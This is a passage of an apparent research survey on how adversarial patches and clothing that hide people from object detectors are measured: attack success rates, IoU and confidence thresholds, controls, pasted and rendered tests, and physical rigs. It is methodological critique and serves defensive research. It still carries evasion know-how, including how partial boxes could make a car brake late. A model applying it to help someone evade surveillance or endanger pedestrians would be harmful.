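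Liang and colleagues found the same split among vision-language models. When they raised the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the conditional success rate rose from 55.2% to 68.6% on PaliGemma 2, which mostly failed by giving no box, and from 20.1% to 95.6% on Qwen3-VL, which always gave a box. A reader who has only the figure at 0.5 cannot tell which kind of failure it describes. Reporting several thresholds solves this with little extra work, and some newer papers do so, including *VFACamou* (2026), which uses thresholds from 0.01 to 0.5.

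### Fragmented boxes, partial boxes and PASR

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* extends this criticism to average precision. The fragmented boxes that lower mAP also raise ASR, because the person counts as missed if no fragment reaches an IoU of 0.5. A single box around only part of the person, such as the upper body, also lowers mAP and raises ASR.

In the paper's example photographs, T-SEA lowers mAP almost to zero even though the detector draws at least one box on every person. With the paper's own patch, the detector also drew boxes around only parts of a person in some images, for instance one on the head and another on the patch and lower body. The team suggests that the patch may have come to resemble a human head.

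The practical attack success rate (PASR) excludes both situations, since any box that touches the person rules out a success. For a person whose correct box is *g*, the rule is:

$$A(g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{IoU}(g,d)=0 \text{ for every predicted box } d\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

PASR is the share of images in which *A* equals 1 for at least one person:

$$\text{PASR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{g\,\in\,\text{image }t}A(g)$$

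Here *T* is the number of images in which the detector found at least one person before the patch was added. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, with 30 correct boxes, 20 boxes around the legs and 50 people without any box, ASR is 70%. PASR is 50%, because the leg boxes touch the person and PASR does not count them as successes.

The next table gives all three scores for patches that the team tested on detectors other than the one used to compute each patch. Each value is an average over eight image collections. The last two columns are for a random pattern on the same detector.

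| Patch and test | mAP | ASR | PASR | ASR, random | PASR, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, computed on YOLOv2, tested on YOLOv3 | 32.22% | 52.28% | 36.16% | 12.09% | 16.99% |
| T-SEA, computed on YOLOv3, tested on YOLOv5 | 59.81% | 39.58% | 45.65% | 16.77% | 22.14% |
| T-SEA, computed on YOLOv2, tested on Faster R-CNN | 53.39% | 32.41% | 26.03% | 17.04% | 23.07% |
| T-shirt patch of 2020, tested on Faster R-CNN | 62.86% | 36.50% | 44.91% | 17.04% | 23.07% |

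On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA has a lower mAP than the T-shirt patch, which suggests a stronger attack. But its PASR is much lower than the T-shirt patch's and only three points above the random pattern's.

PASR is lower than ASR for two of the T-SEA tests and higher for the third. PASR's stricter overlap rule lowers it, and counting images instead of people raises it. Suppose there are ten photographs of four people each. If the detector draws partial boxes on 20 people and completely misses four others, all in the same photograph, ASR is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and PASR is one out of ten, or 10%. If it completely misses eight people, each in a different photograph, and finds everyone else, ASR is 20% and PASR is 80%.

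A high PASR can therefore come from a strong patch or from crowded photographs. Reporting the share of all people who are completely missed would separate these two causes and make the stricter overlap rule directly comparable with ASR.

The zero-overlap rule also has a drawback in crowds. If a patch hides one person completely but the detector finds a second person beside them, the second person's box may overlap the hidden person's by a few pixels, and PASR then counts the hidden person as detected. The threshold of 0.5 was meant to prevent this confusion, so a low threshold works best when people stand apart.

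Both this paper and the AdvCaT paper introduced a stricter rule and a pattern that does well under it. Their arguments about badly fitting boxes still hold, but the size of their patterns' lead over older designs partly reflects what each team optimised for.

### Cars, people counters and alarms

Whether a partial box should count as a detection depends on what the rest of the system does with it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* assumes that a car would slow down for a box around half a pedestrian just as it would for a smaller pedestrian. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, consider a wrongly placed box potentially more dangerous than none, because later parts of the system may be unable to tell it from a correct one, and estimates based on its size will be wrong.

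A simple driving system might estimate a person's distance from the height of the box, by assuming that people are about equally tall. If the box covers only the upper half of someone 10 metres away, the estimate is 20 metres, and the car may brake too late. A system that measures distance with radar would not make this mistake. Liang and colleagues argue that a missing box at least signals a failure, but this is less convincing for driving, since a detector also outputs nothing when the road is empty. Neither paper tested how a car's planning software responds to partial boxes, so the disagreement remains open.

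PASR, the share of images with a hidden pedestrian, is also too coarse for assessing a braking car because it gives a distant person on the pavement the same weight as someone in front of the bumper. To support its rule, the paper cites FMVSS No. 127, a US regulation that requires automatic emergency braking to pass every mandated test. But those tests concern a car's response during a whole approach, whereas PASR concerns single images.

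The paper's filmed trial comes closer, because it also measured the longest unbroken stretch without a detection. This stretch lasted 69 frames (2.30 seconds) for the paper's own patch and between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds for three older patches. The car was moving at about 7 km/h, and the long gap began less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a car covers 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and would have to start braking well before that point. A useful rule for cars would therefore count consecutive misses of a pedestrian in the car's path, at distances where braking can still prevent a collision.

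A people counter needs yet another rule because it reports the number of boxes. A badly placed box doesn't change the count, but a person whose box is split in two is counted twice. In the example of 100 photographs, the detector draws 50 boxes for 100 people, so the count is 50 short whether or not the leg boxes meet an IoU threshold. If it drew two boxes on each of 50 people and none on the other 50, the total would be right even though the count in every photograph was wrong. The suitable measure, which neither ASR nor PASR provides, is the absolute difference between the number of boxes and the number of people in each image, summed over all images.

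Almost any box is enough to trigger an intruder alarm. In street scenes, Liang and colleagues measured similar conditional success rates on YOLO26 (38.7%) and the larger version of Grounding DINO (40.2%). But YOLO26 drew no box at all in 31.0% of the images, compared with only 1.4% for Grounding DINO. If any box labelled as a person triggers the alarm, the patch would have prevented it in nearly a third of the images with YOLO26 and almost never with Grounding DINO.

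A single detected frame can also trigger an alarm. The sequence-level study of 2025 therefore reports both the average share of frames in which the attack succeeds and the share of videos in which the detector's score stays below its thresholds in every frame. In 200 filmed clips, the study's clothing succeeded in 86.2% of frames on average, but the wearer went undetected throughout in only 39.6% of clips. For a version of the clothing computed from single frames instead of sequences, the figures were 71.3% of frames and 4.2% of clips.

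The share of videos in which the wearer escapes detection throughout cannot be calculated from the share of frames alone, because misses cluster. In the study's rendered videos, the clothing succeeded in 94.7% of frames. If each video had 16 frames, like those used to compute the pattern, and the result in each frame were independent, the wearer would escape detection throughout in 0.947¹⁶ = 42% of videos, but the reported figure was 73.6%. The detector's successes were concentrated in a minority of videos, probably those with viewpoints or backgrounds unfavourable to the attack.

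### How confident the detector has to be

The confidence threshold is the other half of the rule. Papers combine the two settings in many ways:

| Paper | Required IoU | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| *AdvReal* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.5 | average over 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* | 0.1 | 0.3 |
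| *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A well-placed box with a score of 0.55 would count as a detection in *AdvReal* and as a successful attack in both thermal studies. A box around the legs with an IoU of 0.3 and a score of 0.8 would count as a detection only in the two papers that require an IoU of at least 0.1.

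Raising the confidence threshold always helps the attacker, because the detector discards more boxes. Liang and colleagues found that the conditional success rate on YOLO26 rose from 40.7% at a threshold of 0.1 to 65.3% at 0.5 and 67.9% at 0.7. On the smaller version of Grounding DINO, it rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 63.6% at 0.3 and 81.2% at 0.4. At the customary thresholds, 0.5 for YOLO26 and 0.3 for Grounding DINO, the attack has similar success rates on both. When both thresholds are set to 0.1, it succeeds about nine times as often on YOLO26. The same confidence score evidently means something different in each model, so using one threshold for every detector does not make a comparison fair.

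Xu and colleagues explain in the appendix to *Adversarial T-shirt* that an operator has to find a compromise by trial, because a lower threshold finds more people but causes more false alarms. They chose 0.7 for both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, and each detector found more than 97% of people in normal clothing at that setting. They also plotted detection rates for normal clothing and for the adversarial shirt at thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, which shows how the result depends on the threshold. The result for normal clothing shows that the threshold was not so high as to make the detectors useless even without the attack, but a lower one could still have found more wearers of the shirt at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

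Hu and colleagues avoided choosing a single threshold by averaging ASR over nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. On YOLOv2 their dress scored 0.893, their T-shirt 0.771, their skirt 0.287 and clothing with a random texture 0.092. This treats all garments alike, but the average is hard to translate into a rate of missed people. If the best well-placed box in a frame has a score of 0.35, the detector finds the person at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and misses them at the other six, so the frame contributes 6/9 = 0.67. That is close to one minus the score, so the average mostly measures how far the pattern lowers confidence.

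Varying only the confidence threshold can also hide the problem of badly fitting boxes. *AdvReal* reports that its pattern's success rate on Faster R-CNN stayed near 100% at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. But the overlap results for the same detector suggest that it was still drawing boxes in the wrong place, which changing the confidence threshold cannot correct.

Unclear settings make published numbers hard to reconcile. For the 2022 texture on YOLOv2, *AdvReal* reports a success rate of 55.63% in its main comparison and 25.76% in its test of overlap thresholds, both at an IoU of 0.5. Most of the ten patterns have a lower rate in the overlap test, and none has a higher one. A lower confidence threshold in that test would explain this, but the paper gives only a general confidence threshold of 0.5.

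### Why the controls need the same rule

A success rate is hard to interpret without the rates for ordinary clothing and a control pattern under the same two thresholds. For example, at an IoU threshold of 0.9 on YOLOv2, *AdvReal*'s pattern succeeds in every image, but plain grey also succeeds in 80.74%.

The confidence threshold also affects how easily a person counts as undetected. In the visible-thermal study, the detectors gave people in ordinary clothes scores above 0.85. To hide someone who scored 0.85, a garment has to lower the score by more than 0.25 at the study's threshold of 0.6, but by only slightly more than 0.05 at a threshold of 0.8. An unusual but harmless print might cause the smaller drop, and a control tested at 0.6 would not show how often that happens at 0.8.

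The thermal study shows why ordinary clothing is not a sufficient control. In its digital test, at a confidence threshold of 0.7, the detector missed 4.65% of rendered people in ordinary clothing, 38.19% of those with a random pattern and 86.38% of those with the adversarial one. The adversarial pattern raised the miss rate by almost 82 points over ordinary clothing, but the random pattern raised it by about 34, so part of the effect required no optimisation. The attack was still strong. If the adversarial pattern hid everyone whom the random one hid, it also hid about 78% of the people whom the detector found in the random pattern.

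For weak attacks, the choice of control can determine whether there appears to be an effect. In *AdvReal*'s main comparison on YOLOv8, NatPatch and random noise both had a success rate of 10.39%, while white clothing had 1.95%. With white clothing as the only control, NatPatch would have looked about five times as effective as no attack. Among the controls, noise caused the most misses on YOLOv8, but grey caused the most on YOLOv11 and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. Testing only one control can therefore make a pattern look more effective than it is.

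Xu and colleagues filmed the wearer next to someone in normal clothes, who served as a control in every frame. A frame counts as a success only if the detector misses the wearer and finds the companion. This excludes frames in which blur or poor light would have hidden anyone, and it ensures that both people are judged by the same detector at the same threshold. The companion replaces the ordinary-clothing baseline, but a control pattern is still needed to show what a random print on the same shirt would have done.

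## Digital tests: pasted patches and rendered people

Digital tests either paste a flat patch onto people in photographs or render a three-dimensional figure wearing the pattern. Software can test many patterns and controls on the same images at the same thresholds, whereas filming a companion in ordinary clothes beside every wearer, as Xu and colleagues did, is slow.

### Pasting a patch onto photographs

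Most pasted-patch tests use INRIA Person, a 2005 collection of 614 training and 288 test photographs of people, mostly upright and in fairly simple surroundings. Some papers use fewer photographs. *AdvReal*, for example, uses 462 for training and 100 for testing. COCO is a much larger collection of everyday scenes, with more clutter and many kinds of object. Researchers compute the patch on the training photographs and score it on the test photographs, so a good score cannot come from fitting the patch to particular people.

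The usual procedure goes back to Thys and colleagues:

1. The detector processes the clean photograph, and software stores its person boxes as ground truth.
2. Software scales the patch to a set fraction of each box and places it over the body.
3. It turns each copy by a random angle and varies its size, brightness, contrast and noise. Researchers always do this while computing the patch, and often while scoring it too.
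4. The detector processes the altered photograph, and software calculates average precision (AP) against the stored boxes.

When the detector's own boxes on unpatched images serve as the ground truth, its AP on those images (clean AP) is always 100%. Hand-drawn boxes give a lower starting point. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, used hand-drawn boxes with YOLOv2 and measured a clean AP for people of 76.13% on one set of photographs and 80.01% on another. An AP of 25% with a patch would be a drop of 75 points from 100%, but only 51 or 55 points from these lower figures.

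Boxes copied from the detector's output on clean photographs leave out people it missed and include its false detections. If the detector mistakes a coat stand for a person, the test counts the coat stand as a person the patch must hide.

### Two recent patches on INRIA

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) examines how resizing affects a patch. When software shrinks a patch from 300 pixels across to 30, each new pixel averages 100 old ones and fine detail disappears. Moving the camera away has much the same effect. The team therefore built patches from larger areas of uniform colour, called superpixels, and compared two of them with AdvPatch, the cardboard design of 2019. The table shows the remaining AP on the INRIA test photographs. All the adversarial patches were computed on YOLOv2, so only the first row is a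 white-box test.

| Detector | Random patch | AdvPatch | Superpixel patch 1 | Superpixel patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23% | 24.97% | 22.23% | 16.28% |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 91.89% | 34.55% | 27.47% | 33.91% |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75% | 33.25% | 37.73% | 44.20% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69% | 74.14% | 62.36% | 66.48% |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45% | 75.29% | 67.70% | 69.14% |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 88.40% | 80.65% | 78.26% | 77.83% |
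| Faster R-CNN | 94.54% | 72.55% | 68.86% | 71.11% |
| DETR (transformer) | 77.68% | 51.22% | 48.89% | 50.61% |

AdvPatch lowered AP by 67 points more than the random patch did on YOLOv2, but by less than 8 points more on YOLOv5x. The five YOLOv5 models share a design and differ mainly in size, so a claim that a patch works on YOLOv5 means little unless the paper names the model.

AP under AdvPatch was 51.22% on DETR and 72.55% on Faster R-CNN, but this gap exaggerates how much better the patch transferred to DETR, because a random patch alone lowered DETR's AP by 22 points. Compared with the random patch, AdvPatch lowered AP by 26 points on DETR and 22 on Faster R-CNN.

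Both superpixel patches did better than AdvPatch on every detector except YOLOv5s, often by only two or three points. Bagley and colleagues picked them from a large series computed with different settings. If they used the test photographs to choose, part of the lead comes from selecting the best of many attempts. They also used one fixed random seed, so the table doesn't show how much a patch varies from run to run. Small changes can have large effects. A version of AdvPatch without the term that favours printable colours left AP at 44.60% instead of 24.97%.

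*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* used the same photographs and also took the detector's output on unpatched images as ground truth. In white-box tests, its patch, TriPatch, reduced mean AP to 0.89% on YOLOv2 and 28.40% on Faster R-CNN. The paper reports 5.66% and 39.41% for AdvPatch.

AdvPatch on YOLOv2 scores 24.97% in one paper and 5.66% in the other. The TriPatch paper found that larger patches work better, so a larger patch relative to the body could explain the difference. So could its 640-pixel images, its use of several IoU thresholds, or a newly computed version of AdvPatch. The 19-point gap between the papers is larger than either new patch's lead over AdvPatch on YOLOv2, which is at most 9 points. A new patch can therefore be compared only with an old one that the same team tested in the same way.

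The TriPatch paper's transfer results are harder to use because the table's heading puts the attacked detectors in the rows, while the text puts them in the columns. If the heading is right, a patch computed on YOLOv2 leaves every detector, including Faster R-CNN, with an AP of 1.15% or less. If the text is right, YOLOv2 is easy to fool with any of the patches, and Faster R-CNN is the hardest to fool on INRIA. The second reading fits the other studies much better.

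The paper also says that its attacks were generally more effective on INRIA than on COCO, but every white-box result in its table is lower on COCO, which means the attacks were stronger there. The paper reports similar results across four random seeds but none for a random control patch, so the effect of merely covering the body is unknown.

### Ninety-four patches and eleven defences

Zheng and colleagues ran a much larger pasted-patch test to compare defences, most of which try to find a patch in the image and erase it. They used 13 attack methods on 11 detectors to compute 94 patches, then pasted each patch onto 1,000 test images from INRIA and COCO, producing 94,000 patched images. They tested each patch on the detector it was computed on, a worst case for the defender.

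Without a defence, average AP for people was 30.74%, ranging from 4.56% on Deformable DETR to 65.14% on YOLOv7. NutNet, the most effective defence, raised the average to 76.53%. PAD reached 76.12% but needed about 30 seconds per image, far too long for live video.

A defence can be good at finding patches without being the best at restoring detections. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, left the fewest people undetected. PAD's masks show one way performance on the two tasks can differ, since they often covered background as well as the patch. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a defence by the detector's AP for people.

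They also report that defences struggle with natural-looking patches, though the small improvements partly reflect how little damage those patches do in the first place. With no defence, NatPatch (listed there as GNAP) left AP at 73.48%, compared with 33.89% for AdvPatch. NutNet raised AP by only 7 points for NatPatch and by 38 for AdvPatch, but the final AP was still higher with NatPatch (80.5%) than with AdvPatch (72.32%).

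Retraining three defences on the new images raised AP by an average of 15.09 points over seven attacks, but the median gain was 8 points. One combination, in which AP rose from 4.17% to 71.29%, accounts for much of the average gain.

Defences that do well against existing patches can still fail when an attacker designs a patch to get past them. In tests with such patches, SAC, the fastest of the nine defences timed, was easy to bypass, while PAD held up relatively well.

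### Rendering a person

A pasted square stays flat and faces the camera even when the person underneath is turned sideways. Rendering avoids this by computing how a curved surface would look from a given camera position. The body, shirt and trousers are meshes, surfaces made of many small connected polygons. The pattern is a flat image that software wraps around the clothing. When the figure turns, part of the pattern disappears from view and the rest looks narrower.

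To add folds, *AdvReal* estimates where body movement stresses the cloth most, typically near the joints, and moves control points there by random amounts. The surrounding cloth follows smoothly, and limiting how far each point moves prevents impossible shapes.

The software places the figure by selecting a box of human proportions in a street photograph. The box determines the figure's size, its distance from the camera and the camera's viewing angle. The software also generates a nearer and a farther position, scaling the figure to keep the same perspective.

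It then adjusts the figure's brightness and contrast to resemble the photograph, and combines the two:

$$\text{image} = M \times \text{figure} + (1-M) \times \text{photograph}$$

*M* is 1 for each pixel that belongs to the figure and 0 everywhere else.

The backgrounds were 562 photographs from nuScenes, a collection recorded by six cameras on a car. Light was adequate in 450 of them and poor in 112. The figures stood 1 to 4 metres from the camera at random angles, and the detector received images of 416 by 416 pixels.

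Rendering a pattern as clothing on a simulated person is more realistic than pasting a square patch onto an image, but it requires more choices. A researcher re-testing someone else's pattern must decide how large to print it, where the seams go and how many pixels each motif gets. Any of these choices can weaken a pattern that worked in its original setting.

### When older patterns lose their effect

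*AdvReal* put seven adversarial patterns and three controls on these figures. The results for YOLOv2, which it presents as white-box, were:

| Pattern | Attack success rate on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| *AdvReal*'s pattern | 89.39% |
| T-SEA | 61.90% |
| Texture of 2022 (AdvTexture) | 55.63% |
| Cardboard patch of 2019 (AdvPatch) | 33.55% |
| T-shirt patch of 2020 | 24.68% |
| NatPatch | 6.06% |
| Camouflage texture of 2023 (AdvCaT) | 0.00% |
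| White (control) | 1.08% |
| Grey (control) | 0.39% |
| Random noise (control) | 0.22% |

The paper reports that the older patterns did much worse than in their original publications. It concludes that they generalise poorly because their designers didn't account enough for body shape, changing light and parts of the body hiding one another.

YOLOv2 detected almost everyone in the control clothing, so the scenes themselves were not confusing. Some patterns also worked well, which shows that rendering does not make every attack fail. NatPatch's low score has independent support, because it was among the weakest patches that Zheng and colleagues examined in their analysis of defence failures.

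AdvCaT's score of zero is harder to attribute to the pattern itself. *AdvReal* also reports 0.00% for it on Faster R-CNN, whereas the paper that introduced AdvCaT reported 99.52% on that detector at the same IoU threshold of 0.5. *AdvReal* attributes its result to AdvCaT's reliance on fine detail, which is lost at longer distances and lower resolution, but the human figures in its own tests stood no more than 4 metres away.

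Resolution is a more plausible cause. If a 416-pixel image blurs the fine detail, the pattern resembles the random camouflage that hid almost nobody in the original AdvCaT test. A wrong print size or an unsuitable version of the pattern would have the same effect. *AdvReal* does not report reproducing the original result and then changing one condition at a time, which would have shown which change made the attack fail.

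The layout may also have put the 2022 texture at a disadvantage. *AdvReal* kept the printed area equal across designs for fairness, and describes an outfit with 14 separate patches, six on the top and eight on the trousers. Hu and colleagues had designed their texture to cover the cloth without gaps so that it would work from every side, and it would have lost that coverage if the re-test cut it into patches.

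*AdvReal*'s own pattern had an advantage because the team computed it with the same renderer and the same kind of figure used in the test. Some of its lead therefore reflects how well it fits this simulation.

The paper also reports inconsistent rates for the older patterns. Most are lower in its test of IoU thresholds, even at the usual threshold of 0.5. T-SEA's two rates, 61.90% and 38.10%, add up to exactly 100%, so one table may give the share of people detected instead of missed, though this could be a coincidence.

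So NatPatch is probably weak, while AdvCaT's zero probably reflects the re-test more than the pattern. The table is reasonable evidence that the other older designs still have some effect on a rendered figure, but poor evidence of the effect's size.

### Whole scenes in a simulator

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, simulated the street as well as the person. They used CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, and tested 13 attacks on people against 48 detectors. Each attack appeared in 7,200 images:

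$$3 \text{ figures} \times 10 \text{ weathers} \times 2 \text{ heights} \times 8 \text{ directions} \times 5 \text{ distances} \times 3 \text{ places} = 7{,}200$$

Each image with an adversarial pattern has two counterparts, one with ordinary clothing and one with random noise, taken from the same position in the same weather. The simulator supplies the correct bounding boxes, so nobody has to draw them or take them from a detector's output.

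The benchmark defines the success rate as the relative fall in recall:

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{recall with the pattern}}{\text{recall without it}}$$

This is essentially the conditional rate, which leaves out people the detector would have missed anyway.

Most attacks on people scored below 20%. The 2022 texture was the most effective, and it also had the highest average among the older patterns in *AdvReal*'s black-box comparison, which used a different simulation.

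Several features of the test lower the rates. One is that it uses 48 detectors, so nearly every result is black-box. A pattern that hid everyone from YOLOv2 but failed against every other model would look almost useless.

The conditions are also harsh, with rain, fog, darkness and distant people. To examine the gap between their results and earlier ones, Lian and colleagues removed such conditions for several attacks on YOLOv7, and the success rates rose notably. They were reproducing results from a paper on hiding vehicles, so the check supports their explanation but doesn't show how much of the gap harsh conditions explain for clothing.

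The statement that most attacks scored below 20% also covers designs with different aims. One of those listed, AdvPattern, was designed to defeat person re-identification, the task of recognising the same individual on different cameras, so its failure to hide people from a detector is unsurprising.

The recall measure may lower the attack success rates further. The benchmark uses mAR50 and defines the 50 as a confidence threshold of 0.5. In standard detection software, the 50 refers to an IoU of 0.5, and the recall calculation includes boxes with very low confidence. If the team used the standard calculation, a pattern that cut a person's score from 0.9 to 0.2 would count as a failed attack, even though a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would miss the person.

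Attacks on vehicles were more effective, cutting average recall by up to half. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because designers of vehicle patterns accounted for three-dimensional shape, while most patterns for people are flat patches. That cannot be the whole explanation, because AdvCaT was designed with 3D models and was still less effective than the 2022 texture. Paint can also cover nearly all of a car, whereas clothing leaves the head and hands visible.

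### Simple and realistic simulation compared

If re-tests in better simulations keep giving lower success rates, simple simulations may systematically overstate how well attacks work. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues examined this with traffic signs in *REAP*. For each of 14,651 signs in real street photographs, they calculated how a sticker would look given the sign's position, angle and lighting.

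In a simple comparison test of the kind common in earlier work, software pasted a clean drawing of a sign onto a photograph and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. The table gives attack success rates on three undefended detectors for patches of two sizes, averaged over 11 groups of signs.

| Patch size and detector | Simple simulation | Realistic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches, Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
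| 10 × 10 inches, YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| 10 × 10 inches, DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches, Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches, YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches, DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test overstated the small patch's success by 29 to 50 points. The gap was smaller for the large patch, at 13 to 18 points, partly because its success rates in the simple test were already close to the maximum. The ranking of signs also changed between the tests, so signs that were easy to attack in one were not reliably easy in the other.

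These figures do not isolate the effect of realistic testing, because Hingun and colleagues also used different images to compute the patches. They used drawn signs for the simple test and real photographs for the realistic one. An effective patch may be harder to compute when every training image looks different, which would widen the gap between the two results.

A separate comparison within the realistic benchmark is cleaner because it changed one part of the rendering at a time. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack's success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a much smaller effect. A patch that stays bright in a dim scene evidently gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The random brightness changes in the usual pasted-patch test do not remove this advantage, because they are not matched to the light in each photograph.

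The paper concludes that success in a simple simulation does not predict success in practice, and *AdvReal* cites it for that claim. However, the paper compared one simulation with another. The team photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, but used them to check how closely the rendered patch matched the photographed one in position and colour. It did not test whether a detector that failed on the rendering also failed on the photograph.

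The size of the gap for signs cannot safely be assumed for clothes. Signs are flat, rigid and of standard dimensions, so one perspective calculation describes them well. Clothing folds and turns out of view, so a simple simulation can get more of it wrong.

### How far a digital ranking holds

A digital test shows every pattern under identical conditions, so a difference between two patterns in one table is real under those conditions, provided that the researchers implemented both equally well. The patterns can rank differently in another kind of test. The next table compares four patterns in the pasted test by Zheng and colleagues, where a lower AP means a stronger attack, and in *AdvReal*'s rendered test.

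| Pattern | Pasted: AP remaining | Rendered: success rate on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.89% | 33.55% |
| T-SEA | 36.57% | 61.90% |
| Texture of 2022 | 44.41% | 55.63% |
| NatPatch | 73.48% | 6.06% |

AdvPatch is the strongest of the four when pasted but third when rendered, and NatPatch is last in both tests. The 2022 texture was designed to work on a turning figure, and it beats AdvPatch in the rendered test, where the figure turns. The two tests also use different detectors and scores, so the turning may not be the only reason the ranking changes.

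Digital tests are also the most practical way to measure transfer, because running one more detector on stored images takes little effort. Running new physical trials for each of the 48 models in *PADetBench* would be difficult.

Larger samples give more precise percentages. For a success rate of 20%, random error is about ±1 percentage point with 7,200 independent images and ±6 points with 192. But the 7,200 images show only three different figures, so they provide little evidence of how the rate varies between people of different build, and showing the same figures in more weather conditions or from more camera angles would not add any.

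The pasted test also assumes an ideal position. The software is given each person's location and puts the patch over the body at a favourable size, even where a bag or another pedestrian would cover it. Labarbarie and colleagues measured the effect of position with patches designed to hide people elsewhere in the image. One patch, placed in the top left corner where it had been computed, lowered AP for people from 76.13% to 59.47%. In the bottom right corner, it lowered AP only from 80.01% to 75.87%. In the original position but with different trained weights for YOLOv2, AP was 75.55%, almost the clean value. These patches were not worn and were trained in only one position, so clothing patterns should tolerate movement better.

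The same study shows that AP can overstate a patch's effect. Another patch lowered AP to 10.56%, but when the team ignored the false boxes that the detector drew on the patch, AP rose to 74.36%, less than two points below the clean value. The detector was still finding nearly all the people it had found before.

Rendering relaxes the assumptions about position and shape, but it still takes the colours in the file as the colours on the cloth.

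## Physical tests with prints, screens and cut-outs

A printer cannot reproduce every colour in a digital file, and the camera then alters the printed colours. Researchers measure the effect of these changes by printing a pattern or showing it on a screen, then photographing it while everything else stays still. They use cardboard figures, posters, paper dolls and household objects instead of people walking about.

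### A screen on a cardboard figure

Bagley and colleagues, whose superpixel patches did slightly better than AdvPatch in most digital tests, built a rig to compare the same patches in front of a camera. With a real person, every new patch means a new print, a slightly different pose and a slightly different position on the body. The team replaced the person with a life-sized cardboard cut-out and the print with a flat screen, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The test had four steps:

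1. The screen shows one patch after another in exactly the same place, at the same size and angle.
2. A camera records each patch from distances of 2 to 9 metres, from up to 45° to either side, and from up to 20° above and below.
3. The team makes the same recordings with a black screen and with random noise, as controls.
4. The detector processes frames from each recording. Software takes the highest detection score in each frame and averages these scores for each patch.

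The team used six cut-outs of celebrities and television characters, including Taylor Swift and Danny DeVito, so the figures differed in height and build.

The detector's scores fell as the camera moved away, even with no patch or with random noise. A low score at 9 metres is therefore evidence of a strong patch only if the control scores much higher. The effect of the adversarial patches generally faded with distance, but the curves had large spikes, and Bagley and colleagues call the performance "erratic". They suggest losses in the camera and ambient lighting as possible reasons.

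As the researchers expected, the patches generally worked best from straight ahead and weakened steadily towards the sides, though some still worked at extreme angles. The superpixel patches beat AdvPatch at most distances and angles, though the paper gives no overall figure for the margin.

These results are white-box. In the digital test, the same patches also lowered average precision on all seven of the other detectors. The team tried its patches on other detectors in physical tests too, but writes that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Those numbers would have been among the most useful in the paper.

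### Average scores and success rates

Bagley and colleagues object that most physical studies either show isolated successes or report an attack success rate over video frames, and that neither allows a fair comparison between patches. One patch may have been tested on easier frames than another.

That is a good argument for controlling the frames, but not for giving up the success rate. On the rig, every patch appears in the same positions, so a success rate would be as fair as an average score. An average score also does not tell the reader whether the detector missed anyone. In this invented example, three patches have the same average over four frames, and the confidence threshold is 0.5:

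| Patch | Highest score in each frame | Average | Frames with no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 4 of 4 |
| Y | 0.90, 0.90, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.45 | 2 of 4 |
| Z | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.15 | 0.45 | 1 of 4 |

The average does not depend on a threshold, and it shows when a patch weakens detections without preventing them. If researchers published the score for every frame, readers could calculate both measures.

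The paper's distance charts use objectness, a score that is not specific to people. If the software takes the highest objectness anywhere in the frame, a box around the screen could keep the score high after the detector stops detecting the cut-out. Counting only boxes that are labelled as a person and overlap the figure would avoid this.

### Why the effect changes with distance

Printed patches also tend to weaken as the camera moves away. Zheng and colleagues photographed their 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from different angles. They report that the detector's average precision recovered from about 60% to 85% as distance increased. However, their 540 frames include only 18 per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle. Part of the trend could come from light and angles that varied between distances.

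In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), Cheng, Hu and colleagues examined why distant patterns look different from digitally shrunken ones. They photographed printed images at several distances and identified three causes: scattering in the air, blurring in the camera, and the filters that cameras apply to make pictures more attractive, such as sharpening and extra contrast.

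Air scatters some of the object's light away and adds light from the sky. For an object of colour $I_0$ at distance $d$, with sky colour $S$ and a scattering rate $\beta$, the camera receives

$$I_d = I_0\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

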